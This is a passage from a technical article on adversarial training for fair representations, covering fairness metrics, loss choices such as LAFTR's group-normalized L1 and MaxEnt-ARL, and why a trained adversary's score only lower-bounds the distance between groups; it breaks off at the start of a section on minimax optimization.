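# Adversarial training for fair representations: unstable optimization and the limits of a fixed adversary family

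## Fair representations and the adversary used to train them

Adversarial training for fair representations is a machine-learning technique for hiding a person's group, such as their sex or race, from anyone who later uses their data to make predictions. It trains two models against each other. The encoder turns each person's record into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the adversary guesses the person's group from those numbers. Training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary guess badly while keeping the representation useful for prediction. The hope is that if the adversary does no better than chance, nobody who builds on the representation can treat the groups differently, whether on purpose or by accident.

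Deleting the column that records sex would be simpler, but it doesn't remove all the information about sex from the data. Edwards and Storkey (2015), who brought adversarial training to this problem in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, point out that information about a deleted variable remains in every other variable that depends on it. For example, occupation and weekly working hours are each weakly related to a person's sex, and a classifier can combine many such variables to predict it.

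### The producer and the users

The technique suits cases where one party prepares the data and others make predictions from it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, call these parties the data producer and the data consumers. The producer runs the original records through the encoder and publishes the output. The consumers then train whatever models they like on that output, and these models are called downstream classifiers. Luo and colleagues give language models such as BERT and GPT-4 as examples of shared representations on which many users already build their own text classifiers.

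The producer cannot supervise these users and often does not know what they intend to predict. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to prediction vendors, as happens in online advertising. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and ignores fairness, while a malicious vendor wants to discriminate. The paper's method, LAFTR, simulates the indifferent vendor with an ordinary classifier during training and the malicious vendor with an adversary. The malicious vendor is the one that matters for safety, because if a vendor who is trying to separate the groups cannot do it, one who isn't trying will not do it by accident.

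### Measuring fairness, and measuring the adversary

Suppose a downstream classifier predicts which of 200 men and 100 women earn more than $50,000 a year. These numbers are invented but fairly close to those of a real census dataset described below.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 |
| Earn over $50,000 | 60 | 10 |
| High earners the classifier accepts | 48 | 6 |
| Low earners the classifier accepts | 14 | 9 |

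Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive outcome to both groups at the same rate. Here it accepts 62 of 200 men (31%) and 15 of 100 women (15%), so the demographic parity gap is 16 percentage points.

Equalized odds compares the groups separately among people with the same true label. Among low earners the classifier accepts 10% of both men and women, which is fine. Among high earners it accepts 80% of the men and only 60% of the women, and this difference of 20 points violates equalized odds. (A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, asks for equality on just one of the two labels.)

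A classifier can satisfy one of these criteria and violate another. One that made no mistakes would accept 30% of the men and 10% of the women. It would satisfy equalized odds exactly, but its demographic parity gap would be 20 points, larger than that of the less accurate classifier in the table. Whenever the groups differ in how often they have the outcome, requiring demographic parity reduces the accuracy a classifier can achieve. Most work on adversarial training has pursued demographic parity despite this.

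The adversary needs a different measure of accuracy because it predicts sex, and there are twice as many men as women. An adversary that always answers "man" is right for 200 of 300 people, or 67%, without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each group, so 100% on men and 0% on women give 50%, the same as random guessing. An adversary that correctly identifies 150 of the 200 men and 55 of the 100 women has an ordinary accuracy of 68%, barely higher than always answering "man", but its balanced accuracy is 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

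Balanced accuracy also measures how unfair decisions based on the adversary's predictions would be. A lender who approved everyone this adversary labels a man would approve 75% of men and 45% of women, a demographic parity gap of 30 points. For a binary attribute, this gap always equals twice the adversary's balanced accuracy minus 100%.

### Where the adversary came from

Training one model to predict what another should hide predates fair machine learning. Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 used a predictor to make the components of a representation independent of each other. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made the approach famous with generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator is trained to distinguish generated data from real data. A year later Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues trained an encoder so that an adversary could not predict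 which of two datasets an example came from. They did this so that a classifier trained on one dataset would work on the other.

Research on fair representations began separately, without an adversary. In 2013 Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed encoding each person as a set of probabilities over clusters, chosen so that the cluster carried no information about the person's group. Edwards and Storkey combined the two lines of research by training an adversary to predict sex or race, where Ganin's group had trained one to predict the dataset of origin. On census data and hospital readmissions, their representations gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the demographic parity gap than Zemel's clusters did over most of the range they tried.

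The approach is still in regular use. *Stride-Net* (2026) applied it to chest X-ray diagnosis, *FairEnc* (2026) to glaucoma detection with several sensitive attributes at once, and *FairITR* (2026) to rules for assigning treatments to patients.

### The objective

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, write the training problem in a compact form:

$$\min_{f,h}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{clf}\big(f(x,a),h\big)-\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(f(x,a),g\big)\Big]$$

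Here x is a person's features and a is the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1. D is the population the records come from, and 𝔼 is the average over D (in practice, over the training data). The encoder f outputs the representation z = f(x, a). Some encoders take only x as input, but an encoder that receives both can process the two groups differently to make their outputs look alike.

The classifier h predicts the label y, such as high or low income, from z. Its error is the classification loss 𝓛_clf, though the formula leaves y implicit. The training adversary g predicts a from z, and its error is 𝓛_adv. The adversary family 𝒢 is the set of models that g may come from. For example, when Balunović and colleagues retrained LAFTR, 𝒢 consisted of networks with one hidden layer of eight units.

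Because 𝓛_adv has a minus sign, maximizing the bracket over g makes 𝓛_adv small, so the adversary becomes as accurate as it can. Minimizing the bracket over f makes 𝓛_adv large and 𝓛_clf small. The classifier h affects only 𝓛_clf, so it learns to predict y.

The number γ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the classification loss when the encoder is trained. Suppose the adversary assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct sex, which gives it a loss of 0.22 under the usual logarithmic loss, and a change to the encoder would lower this probability to 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. With γ = 1, the change improves the encoder's objective as long as it adds less than 0.29 to the classification loss. With γ = 2, the limit rises to 0.58. As a producer increases γ, the resulting encoders hide sex better but predict less accurately.

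Without the classification term, the encoder could minimize the loss uselessly by outputting the same z for everybody. The classification term prevents this, but it preserves only the information that helps predict one particular y. A producer who doesn't know who will use z needs to preserve more, so Edwards and Storkey add a decoder, a fourth network that reconstructs x from z, and penalize the reconstruction error.

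Madras and colleagues relied on the decoder alone when they tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. In that 2018 experiment they encoded the insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the sensitive attribute. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on z for ten medical conditions that had played no part in the encoder's training. Of five approaches, LAFTR came closest to equalized odds on seven of the ten conditions. (Anyone who compares the papers should know that Madras and colleagues swap the letters, with g for the classifier and h for the adversary, and that their adversary's term is a gain, which they add, where Balunović's group subtracts a loss.)

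### One training step

All the models are neural networks, and training adjusts their parameters slightly on each small batch of records. With the settings Madras and colleagues used for census data, one round goes roughly as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of 64 records into 64 representations of eight numbers each.
2. The adversary guesses the sex behind each representation. With the encoder held fixed, the training program computes how each of the adversary's parameters affects its loss and moves them slightly in the direction that lowers it.
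3. The program then holds the adversary fixed and computes the whole bracket of the objective. It traces the adversary's loss back through the adversary to z, and from z into the encoder, which shows how to alter the encoder so that these same guesses get worse. The encoder moves that way while it and the classifier also move to reduce the classification loss.
4. The next batch arrives and the round repeats. LAFTR makes 1,000 passes through the training data.

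Papers schedule the updates differently. Madras and colleagues update the encoder first, which makes little difference over thousands of rounds. Edwards and Storkey spend one batch on the adversary and the next on everything else. The formula calls for the best adversary in 𝒢 against every version of the encoder, but all of them update the adversary only slightly before the encoder changes again. Edwards and Storkey call training the adversary to its optimum each time unrealistic and describe alternation as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence. This weakness makes the training unstable in practice.

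A common shortcut, the gradient reversal layer, merges the second and third steps. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) places it between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the numbers unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes, by a negative number. A single backward pass then improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make the adversary worse. The layer comes from Ganin's work on adapting classifiers to new datasets.

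In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) pretrain one general model on a stream of synthetic tables, picking a random column of each table as the sensitive attribute. Training a new adversary for each table would take too much compute, so they use a single prediction head behind a reversal layer for all of them. A bank can then mark gender as the sensitive column in its own data and predict who earns over $50,000 without retraining the model.

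When training ends, the producer freezes the encoder and discards the classifier and the training adversary. There are two ways to check the result. One is to train a downstream classifier on z with no fairness term and measure its gaps on new data. The other is to train a new model, the test adversary, from scratch against the frozen encoder and measure how often it guesses the attribute correctly.

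### Three losses for the adversary

The formula leaves 𝓛_adv open, and the main methods differ mostly in how they fill it in. Edwards and Storkey use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers that output probabilities. If g(z) is the probability that the adversary assigns to a = 1, the loss for one person is

$$-\big[a\log g(z)+(1-a)\log(1-g(z))\big]$$

and the training program averages this over everyone in the batch. The loss is smooth and easy to optimize. Its drawback in this setting, according to Madras and colleagues, is that an average over everyone counts mostly the larger group.

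They illustrate this with a one-bit representation, z. Scaled to 1,000 people, 950 belong to group 0, of whom 920 have z = 0 and 30 have z = 1. The other 50 belong to group 1, of whom 30 have z = 0 and 20 have z = 1. The bit carries information about group membership, since 3% of group 0 have z = 1 against 40% of group 1. An adversary that minimizes cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of about 3% when z = 0 and 40% when z = 1. Both are below one half, so turning them into firm guesses gives "group 0" for everybody, and the measured difference between the groups is zero.

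LAFTR instead averages the adversary's absolute error within each group and adds the two averages:

$$\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{D_0}|g(z)-a|\;+\;\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{D_1}|g(z)-a|$$

D₀ and D₁ are the members of the two groups. This is the group-normalized L1 loss, which gives both groups equal weight regardless of size. In the example, the best adversary now guesses group 1 whenever z = 1. It errs on 3% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. One minus the sum of those errors is 0.37, which is the difference between the groups in how often they have z = 1. When the adversary outputs only 0 or 1, one minus the loss always equals the demographic parity gap of a classifier that copies the adversary. The highest value that any adversary could reach is the statistical distance between the groups, which is also the largest gap that any downstream classifier can show.

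The example slightly overstates the weakness of cross-entropy. The adversary's probabilities, 3% and 40%, still differ, so an encoder trained against them would receive a signal to remove the difference. The cross-entropy score only fails to reflect the size of the gap. Madras and colleagues concede that the L1 loss can be difficult to optimize with gradients. In their 2018 comparison on census data, it gave the higher accuracy where the demographic parity gap was smallest. Elsewhere the improvements were uneven, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

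For equalized odds, LAFTR splits the data into four cells, one for each combination of group and label, and gives the adversary the label as an extra input. Beutel and colleagues had achieved something similar in 2017 by keeping cross-entropy and changing which people the adversary trains on. Training the adversary only on high earners pushes the encoder to treat high-earning men and women equally, which is equal opportunity. Training it on equal numbers of men and women made it much more effective than using a sample with the natural imbalance, and the results varied less between runs.

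In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019), Roy and Boddeti objected to the encoder's objective. An encoder trained to maximize the adversary's cross-entropy does best when the adversary is confidently wrong. If the adversary gives a man a 50% probability of being a man, its loss is 0.69; if it gives him 10%, the loss is 2.30. The second outcome gives the encoder a better score, but a new adversary could recover the attribute by reversing the guess. An adversary that kept up with the encoder would soon reverse its own guess, so the objection matters when training stops before the two converge.

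MaxEnt-ARL (maximum entropy adversarial representation learning) gives the encoder and the adversary different objectives. The adversary still minimizes cross-entropy. The encoder minimizes the classification loss plus a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's output and a uniform distribution. For a binary attribute, the target is an output of 50% for everyone, which is the point of maximum entropy, or uncertainty. With three or more groups, the divergence can differ between outputs that have the same cross-entropy. For example, if a person belongs to the first of three groups, the adversary might output probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, or one third each. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the true group, so it is the same for both outputs up to rounding, although the first is plainly more informative.

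The encoder's gain is no longer the adversary's loss, so the game is not zero-sum and does not fit the single min–max formula. The encoder's update never uses the true value of a, so records that omit the person's sex can still help train it.

*Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) changes the architecture more than the loss. The encoder keeps everything about a person, and a second network then masks the parts that reveal *a* by multiplying each component by a number between 0 and 1. The adversary's signal reaches only this masking network, and the adversary gets about ten updates for each update of the rest of the model.

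### The Adult dataset

Many experiments on these methods use *Adult* (Becker and Kohavi, 1996), an extract from the 1994 US census. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists it as containing 48,842 people with 14 features each, including age, education and type of employer. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. Jaiswal and colleagues name age as the sensitive attribute in their *Adult* experiment, but they report that its largest group makes up 67% of the data, which is also the share of men.

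In the Adult dataset, 30.6% of men earn over $50,000, and women make up 15% of the high earners, according to Beutel and colleagues. This means about 11% of women earn that much. Perfect predictions would therefore have a demographic parity gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so a representation that closes the gap has to lose some accuracy.

The Adult dataset is old, and researchers have complained about it for years. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and colleagues offered newer census tasks to replace it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still counted Adult among the field's three de facto benchmark datasets, and ran its experiments on both the old and new versions. Kenfack and colleagues built 120 test tasks from 2018 census surveys.

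Results on Adult are easy to misread because 67% of the people in it are men. If a paper reports ordinary accuracy, an adversary with 67% accuracy does no better than always answering "man". If the paper reports balanced accuracy, the same 67% means that a user could build a classifier with a demographic parity gap of 34 points.

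## Why an adversary's score is only a lower bound on group distance

A producer who publishes a representation wants to know the largest demographic parity gap that any user could create with it. An adversary's score is only the gap that one model creates. The largest possible gap can't be smaller than that, but it can be much larger. In the worst case, the score is 0 and the largest possible gap is 1.

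### The largest gap that any test can find

Take any rule μ that turns a representation z into a 0 or a 1, and call it a test. Madras and colleagues define its test discrepancy as the difference between the groups in how often it outputs 1:

$$d(\mu)=\big|P(\mu(z)=1\mid a=0)-P(\mu(z)=1\mid a=1)\big|$$

The statistical distance between the groups is the largest discrepancy over all tests:

$$\Delta=\sup_{\mu}\,d(\mu)$$

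The symbol sup, short for supremum, works like a maximum over every possible test, including enormous neural networks, lookup tables and rules nobody has thought of.

A downstream classifier that accepts or rejects people based on z is one of these tests, and its discrepancy is its demographic parity gap, so that gap can't exceed Δ. The same limit applies to randomized classifiers, because a classifier that accepts people with some probability is a mixture of yes-or-no rules, and its gap is at most the largest gap among them.

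A small invented example shows which test achieves the maximum. Suppose z can take only four values, which men and women have at these rates:

| Value of z | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Women | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A classifier accepts some values and rejects the rest. Accepting A adds 30 points to the men's lead and accepting B adds 10, while accepting C subtracts 10 and accepting D subtracts 30. The best choice is therefore A and B, which accepts 70% of men and 30% of women, so Δ is 0.40. A classifier that accepted A and C instead would have a gap of 20 points, and no classifier could have a gap above 40.

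The same reasoning works when z is a list of real numbers. Write p₀(z) and p₁(z) for the probability densities of z in the two groups. The difference in acceptance rates is then

$$\int \big(p_0(z)-p_1(z)\big)\,\mu(z)\,dz$$

and this is largest when μ accepts exactly the points where p₀ is at least p₁. Balunović and colleagues prove that this test attains the supremum. As an adversary, it guesses whichever group makes the observed z likelier. Its balanced accuracy is the average of P(μ = 1 | a = 0) and 1 − P(μ = 1 | a = 1), which comes to (1 + Δ)/2, or 70% in the example. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, write the result from the user's side: every classifier's demographic parity gap is at most twice the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy, minus one.

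The optimal guess doesn't depend on group sizes. In the one-bit example of the previous section, most people with z = 1 belong to group 0, but the optimal adversary still assigns them to group 1 because z = 1 is more likely in group 1 than in group 0.

If producers could run the optimal adversary, there would be little left to discuss. To run it they need p₀(z) and p₁(z), and an ordinary neural encoder doesn't provide them. Balunović and colleagues explain that such an encoder can send many different records to the same z, so nobody can trace the density of z back to the density of the records. Estimating Δ directly from samples is also hard in general, as Jovanović and colleagues note. Adversarial training uses a small trained network in place of the optimal adversary. (Some special encoders do allow producers to compute or bound Δ, and a later section covers them.)

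### What LAFTR's "upper bounds" refer to

Madras and colleagues nevertheless present their adversarial objectives as upper bounds on unfairness. The theorem behind this is correct. For any downstream classifier, an adversary can guess that each person the classifier accepts belongs to the group it accepts more often, and that each person it rejects belongs to the other group. This adversary's score equals the classifier's demographic parity gap. The optimal adversary scores at least as high, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every downstream classifier.

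The comparison with the optimal adversary fails in practice. LAFTR trains an adversary with one small hidden layer, and nothing guarantees that it scores as high as an adversary copied from some user's much larger classifier. The paper states its bounds "in the limit of adversarial training" and warns that a producer with a weak adversary will underestimate what a malicious vendor can do. A reader who misses these qualifications could easily take the training adversary's final score for a guarantee. Balunović and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on Δ. Jovanović and colleagues make the same criticism of a group of papers that includes LAFTR. These papers give a sound bound on the gap in terms of a quantity that nobody can compute, then optimize a trained network in its place.

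A weaker guarantee holds if the adversary family contains every classifier that users will ever train, along with the reversal of each. The best adversary in the family then bounds the gaps of all those classifiers, even if Δ is larger. A producer who could restrict users to logistic regression might rely on this. Jovanović and colleagues reject such guarantees because fair representations are meant for settings where the producer has no control over users' models.

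### Three gaps between the score and Δ

Let 𝒢 be the adversary family and write

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{G}}=\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}} d(g)$$

for the largest discrepancy that any member of it achieves. A maximum over fewer tests can't be larger, so Δ_𝒢 ≤ Δ. Now let ĝ be the adversary that training actually produces, d(ĝ) its discrepancy on the whole population, and d̂(ĝ) the discrepancy that somebody measures on a finite sample. The total shortfall splits into three parts:

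$$\Delta-\hat d(\hat g)=\underbrace{\Delta-\Delta_{\mathcal{G}}}_{\text{family gap}}+\underbrace{\Delta_{\mathcal{G}}-d(\hat g)}_{\text{optimization gap}}+\underbrace{d(\hat g)-\hat d(\hat g)}_{\text{estimation gap}}$$

For instance, Δ might be 0.60, the best member of the family might reach 0.45, the trained adversary 0.30, and its measured score 0.33. The family gap and the optimization gap are then 0.15 each, and the estimation gap is −0.03. The producer sees only the 0.33, so they can't tell that Δ is 0.27 higher or how much each gap contributes to the difference.

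The family gap is never negative. More data and longer training don't reduce it, since it depends only on which models the producer allowed.

The optimization gap is never negative either, because a member of the family can't score higher than the best member. Better training does reduce this gap. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) argues this for logistic regression, whose loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum. A second-order optimizer can therefore provably find the logistic regression with the lowest loss. Neural adversaries are much harder to optimize, partly because the encoder keeps changing the two distributions while the adversary is learning to separate them.

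The estimation gap can have either sign. It is usually negative when someone scores an adversary on its own training records, because a large network can memorize which records belong to women. Such a network could score close to 1 on those records even if Δ were 0. Strictly, then, only the population score d(ĝ) is a lower bound on Δ, and the measured score needs an allowance for sampling error before it can serve as one.

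When an adversary is tested on new people, the margin of error is easy to calculate. Balunović and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, and the same calculation works for any adversary fixed before the test. With about 3,500 people from each group, the measured discrepancy is within 5 points of the true one with 95% confidence. Their test set from the Adult census data has 15,060 people, about 4,900 of them women, so the margin is about 4 points. Their test set from Communities and Crime, another common benchmark, has only 399 communities, about 170 of them in the smaller group. The margin there is about 23 points, so even a fairly successful adversary establishes only a small lower bound on the distance between the groups.

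A test adversary that succeeds is therefore much stronger evidence than one that fails. Suppose one reaches 65% balanced accuracy on the Adult test set, which is a discrepancy of 0.30. Subtracting the margin shows, with 95% confidence, that Δ is at least about 0.26. This bound holds however the adversary was found and whether or not a better one exists. A malicious user could also deploy the same adversary as a classifier.

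If the test adversary scores 50%, the lower bound on Δ is 0, which adds no information because a distance is never negative. The score shows that this adversary can't tell the groups apart and, if training found the best member of its family, that no other member can either. Other adversaries might still be able to.

### An example where the adversary learns nothing

Four points are enough to show the family and optimization gaps at their worst. Let z have two coordinates, and let the two groups be the same size. Group 0 is split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group 1 is split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR) because a person belongs to group 1 when exactly one coordinate is positive.

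Each coordinate alone is useless for guessing the group, since in both groups it is 1 half the time and −1 half the time. But the test "is the product of the coordinates positive?" accepts everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, so Δ is 1.

Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant and turns it into a probability. With the weights and constant at zero, it gives everyone a probability of 1/2. Increasing the weight on the first coordinate would improve its guess at one point of each group and worsen its guess at the other, and these effects cancel. The effects of changing the second weight or the constant also cancel out. The gradient is therefore zero, and because the cross-entropy loss is convex, this is the best fit. The adversary would still end up predicting 1/2 for everyone with more data, a better optimizer or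 a different starting point.

The encoder then receives no training signal from the adversary. That signal is the derivative of the adversary's loss with respect to z, which is proportional to the adversary's weights, and those weights are zero. If the encoder ever produces this arrangement, the adversarial term won't push it away, even though the product of two coordinates of z reveals the group.

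Logistic regression can do better than this when judged by discrepancy. Thresholding its output at 1/2 splits the plane with a straight line, and a line can separate the point (1, 1) from the other three. The half-plane containing that point has half of group 0 and none of group 1, so the discrepancy is 1/2. No line does better, because the segment joining group 0's points crosses the segment joining group 1's, which makes it impossible for a line to separate the groups completely. The table compares three adversaries. The half-plane row uses a logistic regression with weights of 1 on both coordinates and a constant of −1 to estimate the probability that a point is in group 0.

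| Adversary | Cross-entropy | Discrepancy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting logistic regression (always 1/2) | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| Logistic regression that cuts off (1, 1) | 0.997 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Sign of the product of the coordinates | close to 0 | 1 | 100% |

The half-plane adversary separates the groups better than the constant does, but its cross-entropy is worse because it assigns high probability to the wrong group for the people at (−1, −1). The family gap here is 0.5. The optimization gap is another 0.5, even though the optimizer fully minimized cross-entropy, because the adversary with the lowest cross-entropy isn't the one with the largest discrepancy. The convexity argument for logistic regression therefore rules out a gap in the loss but does not rule out a gap in discrepancy.

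With LAFTR's group-normalized L1 loss, a logistic regression can approach the half-plane's score of 0.5 as its weights grow, so the best fit is no longer useless. But the loss is still flat at the constant prediction, and training that starts near it may take a long time to move away.

Enlarging the family slightly fixes this particular case. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of z₁ + z₂, which is 2 for everyone in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. But the producer has to know that the family needs enlarging, and can't learn this from the logistic adversary's score, which would be the same for a representation that hid the group.

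### The same bound in terms of information

Many papers describe the goal as reducing the mutual information between z and a, which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about a:

$$I(z;a)=H(a)-H(a\mid z)$$

H(a) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the sensitive attribute, and H(a | z) is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of z. For two groups of equal size, H(a) is 0.693 using natural logarithms. The mutual information is then 0 if z contains no information about the group and 0.693 (one bit) if z determines it.

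An adversary's cross-entropy provides an estimate of H(a | z), and the estimate errs in one direction only. Write CE(g) for the cross-entropy of an adversary g that assigns probabilities to the groups. Then

$$H(a)-\mathrm{CE}(g)=I(z;a)-\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(a\mid z)\,\|\,g(a\mid z)\big)$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the groups given z and the adversary's probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two match. So the left-hand side, which the producer can estimate, is at most the mutual information.

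Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, base their criticism of adversarial training on this inequality. A producer who wants to make the information small should minimize an upper bound on it, but adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. They add that the gap between the lower bound and the information can be arbitrarily large when the family of adversaries is restricted, as it always is in practice, and that the usual brief updates don't find the best adversary in the family.

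The encoder can reduce the left-hand side of the equation in two ways. It can remove information about the group, which lowers I(z; a), or rearrange that information so that the adversary detects less of it, which raises the divergence. The objective rewards both equally. In the XOR example, the logistic adversary's cross-entropy is 0.693, so the left-hand side is 0, even though the true information is 0.693, the maximum possible.

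The same inequality is harmless in the other half of the objective, where the classifier's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the information between z and the label y. The producer is trained to keep that information high, and raising the bound guarantees that the information is at least that large, whereas lowering the adversary's score does not guarantee that the group distance is small.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small I(z; a) limits the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier. To use their theorem, a producer needs an upper bound on I(z; a), and an adversary can't supply one. Luo and colleagues, who reuse the theorem, point out that it bounds an increasing function of the gap rather than the gap itself, so the producer must also convert that bound into a bound on the gap. The conversion matters because a small amount of information can allow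 a large gap. For example, in a population with equal numbers of men and women, a one-bit representation that equals 1 for 57% of men and 43% of women carries about 0.01 nats of information about sex, out of a possible 0.693. A lender who approves everyone with z = 1 would still create a gap of 14 percentage points.

The direction of the bound still causes confusion. *FAST-CAD* (2025), which applies adversarial training to stroke diagnosis, includes a lemma that gives an upper bound on the mutual information in terms of the accuracy of the discriminator (the paper's name for the adversary). The proof uses the optimal Bayes discriminator, and the paper then concludes that adversarial training controls the information through the discriminator's accuracy. That follows only if the trained discriminator is optimal. In the XOR example, the logistic adversary's accuracy is 50%, the same as with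 no information, although the representation carries one bit about the group. Any valid upper bound based on this accuracy alone must therefore be at least one bit.

### Information that a restricted model can use

One response is to accept that adversaries are limited and to define information relative to them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer in the definition of mutual information with the best member of a chosen family of predictors. In the notation used here:

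$$H_{\mathcal{G}}(a\mid z)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(a\mid z)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{G}}(z\to a)=H_{\mathcal{G}}(a)-H_{\mathcal{G}}(a\mid z)$$

The symbol inf works like a minimum, so H_𝒢(a | z) is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach with z, and H_𝒢(a) is the lowest it can reach without z. The difference is the usable information. The definition requires that the family's members can ignore z, which neural networks can do by setting some weights to zero. If 𝒢 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

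This describes exactly what adversarial training with cross-entropy does. If the adversary outputs probabilities through a softmax layer (the usual final layer of a classifier) and can ignore its input, H_𝒢(a) equals the true entropy H(a), which the encoder can't change. Minimizing usable information then means maximizing the best adversary's cross-entropy, which is the encoder's objective. So adversarial training, if it works perfectly, minimizes the information usable by its own adversary family. Under the same conditions, the usable information is never lower for a larger family and may be higher.

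Xu and colleagues explain usable information with the example of encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could recover the text. For a reader without the key or the time to break the encryption, the usable information is close to zero. Decryption raises the usable information, although it adds nothing to the message.

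By the data processing inequality, no computation on z can increase the mutual information between z and a. Computation can increase usable information, however, and this matters for a producer who gives a representation to strangers. In the XOR example, the information usable by logistic regression is 0, but it rises to 0.693 if a user adds a column containing the product of the two coordinates, with no new data about anybody. A user might do this innocently, since adding products of columns is a routine way to improve a linear model. The producer would have to guard against the adversary family combined with every transformation that users might apply first.

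Xu and colleagues' 2020 experiments with three adversary families fit this account. Representations trained against one family usually leaked more to the others (a later section gives recovery rates on tabular data). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representation learning in general. A representation that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of information about it but little that a given model can use.

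The restricted definition's one real advantage is that people can estimate it. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information measured on a sample lies close to its population value when the family isn't too complex. Their error bound has one term that grows with the family's complexity and another that depends on the sample size and on how extreme the predicted probabilities may get. The guarantee is fairly loose, since for 15,060 people and probabilities kept between 5% and 95%, the second term alone is about 0.13 at 95% confidence, while the entropy of sex in the Adult data is only about 0.63. Mutual information in many dimensions has no comparable guarantee, so a producer can measure the leakage to a limited adversary with some confidence but can hardly measure the total leakage.

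### Weak discriminators in generative networks

Research on generative adversarial networks ran into the same problem earlier. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the generator's artificial data can have a different distribution from the real data even when the discriminator ends up guessing at random.

They define the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average output that any network in a given class achieves. This is the same form as Δ_𝒢, with real and artificial data in place of the two groups. They then prove that a class of networks with p parameters can't reliably tell a distribution from a long enough list of points drawn from it. The distance between the two is at most ε when the list has roughly p/ε² points, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This happens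 because a limited number of parameters allows only a limited number of substantially different networks, and with enough points, every one of those networks has nearly the same average output on the list as on the full distribution.

The same construction applies to fair representations. Suppose the men's representations are spread continuously over some region, and the women's all lie on a fixed list of points drawn at random from the men's distribution. A lookup table that checks whether z is on the list accepts every woman and practically no man, so Δ is 1, but a small network finds a difference of at most ε. The adversary that Madras and colleagues used on the Adult data has eight inputs, eight hidden units and 81 parameters, so p/ε² is about 8,100 when ε is 0.1. This is only a rough scale because the constant is unknown, but it is well within the size of ordinary datasets.

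Arora and colleagues point out that training on more examples wouldn't help the small network, because it is limited by its capacity. The theorem shows that the adversary's score wouldn't reveal such arrangements if trained encoders arrived at them, but it doesn't show that they do.

The obvious remedy is a richer family. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) studies when a class of discriminators is rich enough that a distance of exactly zero implies identical distributions. It is sufficient that weighted sums of discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. Even a family as simple as half-planes can detect every difference, by a classical theorem of Cramér and Wold, so the best half-plane in the XOR example detects some difference even though it misses half of Δ. But the guarantee applies only when the distance is exactly zero, so a producer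 who measures 0.02 on a finite sample can't use it. The paper also shows that sample scores track population scores well only if the class is small enough. Enlarging the family therefore shrinks the family gap but makes the estimation gap harder to control.

Later theoretical results cover special cases in which a weak discriminator is enough. According to *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), some generators and discriminators can be matched so that a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. These results require a generator that can produce the real distribution exactly. Even then, they would not bound Δ for a fair representation, because two groups can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still be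 perfectly separable. For example, if every man has z = 0 and every woman has z = 0.001, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 and Δ is 1.

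## Why the minimax problem is hard to solve

Training can fail to find an adversary that separates the groups perfectly, even when the adversary family contains one. This optimization gap arises because the encoder is trained to minimize the same objective that the adversary is trained to maximize, and each update to one changes the gradient for the other. An ordinary neural network is trained only to minimize a single function.

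### Convexity and concavity

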